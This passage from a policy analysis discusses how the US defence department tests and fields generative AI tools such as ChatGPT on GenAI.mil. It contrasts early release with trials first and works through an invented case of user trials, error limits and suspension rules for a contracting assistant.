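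The exclusion removes only these AI-specific procedures, so some other duties to test remain. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a new manual, 5000.103, sets policy and procedures for cyber testing during development across all department systems. That includes chatbots, but a cyber test would not normally measure how many false answers an officer accepts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports broader testing during development, but it is only advisory.

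CDAO's GenAI Toolkit covers a project's design, development, deployment and use. It added 33 tools for generative AI to the older Responsible AI Toolkit, along with a screening guide to help teams decide whether generative AI suits the job. CDAO describes the toolkit as "a technical resource" for a federated approach, in which each organisation governs its own projects.

For the later stages, CDAO has published self-assessment questions for teams to use before release. They cover whether the team has chosen measures that suit the task, tested both the components and the integrated system, set up continuous monitoring, and established clear indicators for retiring the tool. These are good questions, but none includes a passing score, so a team could answer yes to all of them after a trial in which officers caught only 10% of planted errors. On the toolkit's later page, CDAO promises end users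 assurance about a product's efficacy and presents the toolkit as a way to meet performance goals and risk tolerance, but the team still has to choose those goals itself.

Several people share the decision to release a tool. An authorising official accepts the security risk of running it on a network. The Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) tells developers and system owners to get that official's approval and to test their tools in a controlled environment so that they "operate as expected". The memo discourages commands from banning generative AI and makes them responsible for identifying who will reduce the remaining risk. It says users should "distrust and verify all outputs" and are responsible for decisions they make with the tool's help.

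The authorising official judges security, and the user judges one answer at a time. The memo names nobody who must decide whether users catch enough errors for the tool to be fit for a particular task. The developer runs the tests and can also define what "as expected" means. An organisation can give this decision to the commander who would have to answer for any harm, such as the head of contracting. That person should see the results of the user trial and sign separately from the authorising official.

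### Seven months of preparation for ChatGPT

The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June, an OpenAI manager expected it to go live in July (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). The department released it on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

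Two articles on the launch, MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, describe the accreditation, the features and the intended work, but give no error rate and mention no user trial. The department or OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. ExecutiveGov quotes Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government sales, as saying that the product pairs powerful tools with "meaningful human judgment". A trial with planted errors could test that claim by measuring how often human judgement changed a wrong outcome.

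Such a trial didn't have to delay the launch. Comparing two groups of 32 officers takes less than a day of each officer's time. Even with several weeks for preparation and scoring, the trial could have run alongside the security tests.

The department promised training for users of the platform, which was first released with Google's Gemini. Soon after the launch, however, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

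### Learning in use or proving first

Task Force Lima made a careful case for early use. CDAO reported that units were finding both useful applications and unforeseen problems through pilots, and recommended more pilots, with test teams embedded in each. Models and their limitations change quickly, so a tool delayed two years for a perfect test may be obsolete by the time it is fielded. During the delay, staff who have no approved tool may put government data into a public one. The task force wanted the department to expand its own secure platforms partly to prevent such spills.

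The department's January 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on speed. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three coordinated memoranda that set a "wartime-speed" agenda. One of them requires the department to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, reports that the strategy's flagship efforts are to have single accountable leaders, measurable outcomes and rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning". After the August launch, an official told Vincent that the department must experiment and deploy faster than its adversaries can adapt.

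The strategy and the task force both favour testing in use, but they would expose very different numbers of people to an untested tool. The task force wanted the department to learn from experiments before deploying tools to its whole workforce. GenAI.mil opened to a workforce of 3 million. A tester embedded in a pilot with 40 users can find out what went wrong last week, but doing the same across GenAI.mil would take an enormous number of testers. The task force's report is therefore weak support for releasing a tool to everyone at once.

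People who want proof first can argue that failure accelerates learning only when someone notices it. A crashed drone is obvious, but a wrong spending limit may go unnoticed in a signed contract for years. A general release also leaves no group without the guardrails for comparison, so nobody can tell how many errors they prevent. People may also learn less from a serious failure than they should. The false report on the Chinese ship's cargo nearly caused a boarding in the spring, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Yet TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

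Some officials argue that pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster may raise the risk of mistakes, according to Newsit's *Λάθος πληροφορία από ΑΙ λίγο έλειψε να ξεκινήσει πόλεμο των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of CNN's report. One source added that there is no real guidance on how a human in the process will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire when AI helps select targets. The officials are unnamed, and their views don't establish how much speed contributes to errors.

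Trials can't prove very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a tool causes a disastrous decision in fewer than 1 case in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 representative cases without one. At 50 cases a day, that would take 6,000 working days of users' time, so insisting on such proof in effect means refusing the tool.

Whether to release a tool early or run a trial first depends largely on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a travel-claims assistant saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims, or about 1,700 hours, and causes 100 overpayments of $200. The office can find and recover most of that $20,000 in an audit, so it makes sense to release the tool early and improve it in use. A wrong contract costs more, is harder to undo, and is common enough for a trial of ordinary size to measure, so in that case the trial should come first.

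When a report could justify boarding a foreign ship, one failure may be too many, so the force can't rely on learning from failures in use, and no feasible trial can rule out a rare one. The organisation has to limit what the tool's answer can cause, for example by having people identify the cargo. A trial can then test whether they do this themselves under pressure. This problem will arise more often as models move to classified networks. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on such networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

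### A worked decision for the contracting tool

In this invented case, a command with 400 contracting officers wants to field the regulation finder, and the head of contracting will decide whether to do so. Before the trial she signs a list of limits, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. She sets the limit on wrong purchases at 10 per 1,000 because past audits found about that many when officers looked up the rules by hand.

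In earlier component tests, 20 of 1,000 answers were still wrong after the automated checks. The team then runs the trial described above, with 32 officers in each group and ten planted errors among each officer's 50 purchases. Officers with ordinary links catch 48% of the errors, and those who see the passage beside the claim catch 66%. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, the true improvement is probably between about 7 and 28 percentage points, so the command adopts the display. The table gives the results for the group that used the display.

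| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | At least 60% | 66% |
| Correct answers rejected | At most 5% | 3% |
| Average time per purchase | Less than the 14 minutes it takes by hand | 9 minutes |
| Wrong purchases per 1,000, best estimate | At most 10 for a restricted release | 7 |
| Wrong purchases per 1,000, cautious estimate | At most 10 for a general release | 13 |

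The best estimate multiplies the share of answers that are wrong (2%) by the share of those errors that officers missed (34%). The cautious estimate uses the upper ends of the two 95% confidence intervals, about 3.1% and 41%. Both estimates leave out mistakes that officers make when the tool is right. The tool passes the test for a restricted release but not for a general one.

The head of contracting therefore releases the tool to 40 officers for ten weeks. They may use it only for purchases of up to $15,000, which the command can usually cancel or correct. The tool can't send messages or change records. Each officer handles about eight purchases a day, so together they handle about 16,000 over the ten weeks.

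The system links its log of each answer to the contract number. If someone finds that the tool missed a rule, the command can identify every purchase that relied on the affected answers. When an officer reports a wrong answer, the tool's owner has one working day to warn others who asked similar questions. When an error has led to a signed contract, the owner preserves the log, and someone outside the project investigates. The command doesn't rely on officers' reports alone, because officers who have stopped checking the tool's answers won't notice errors to report.

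Each week, a specialist who didn't choose the tool checks a random sample of 500 purchases. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours, a full working week for one person. The command uses the results as evidence for a general release and as the main test for suspending the tool. It suspends the tool if the specialist finds nine or more wrong purchases in a week. A tool that stays at 7 wrong purchases per 1,000 would trigger this rule in about one week in 100, while one that worsened to 20 per 1,000 would trigger it in about two weeks out of three. The command also suspends the tool at once if it exposes a restricted file or if a single wrong answer causes an unrecoverable loss.

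Suspension is realistic only because the officers still look up some rules by hand every week. As a similar safeguard, Manual 5000.101 requires testers of the systems it covers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

If the specialist finds no more than 35 wrong purchases among the 5,000 checked, the upper limit on the error rate is below 10 per 1,000, and the head of contracting can extend the tool to all 400 officers for the same kind of purchase. If the specialist finds 45, the upper limit is about 12 per 1,000, and she has to improve the tool or continue the restricted release. Larger purchases would need a new decision, because the ten weeks produced no evidence about them.

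Approval covers the tool as the team tested it, and each kind of change calls for different tests.

| What changes | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | All component tests, and a short trial with users |
| Some documents in the existing collection | Questions whose governing rule has changed |
| The addition of a new collection | Tests of retrieval and claim checking; attack tests if outsiders could have written any of it |
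| The users, such as new recruits or another branch | The user trial |
| The task | The hazard analysis and every test that depends on it |

A new model needs a trial with users even if it scores better than the old one, because its remaining errors may be harder to spot. The command keeps a panel of 12 officers for these trials. If each officer checks for ten planted errors, the panel can measure a catch rate of 66% to within about 12 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a fall to 45%, but not a fall of five points. The panel's work takes one day, so a retest can fit within the strategy's 30-day limit if the team has the cases and scorers ready.

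The contract should require the vendor to give notice before the model changes and to keep the old version available until the retest is complete. Otherwise the command may learn of an update only when its error count rises. The team also has to replace some of the planted errors for each retest, because officers who have seen them before will catch them from memory.
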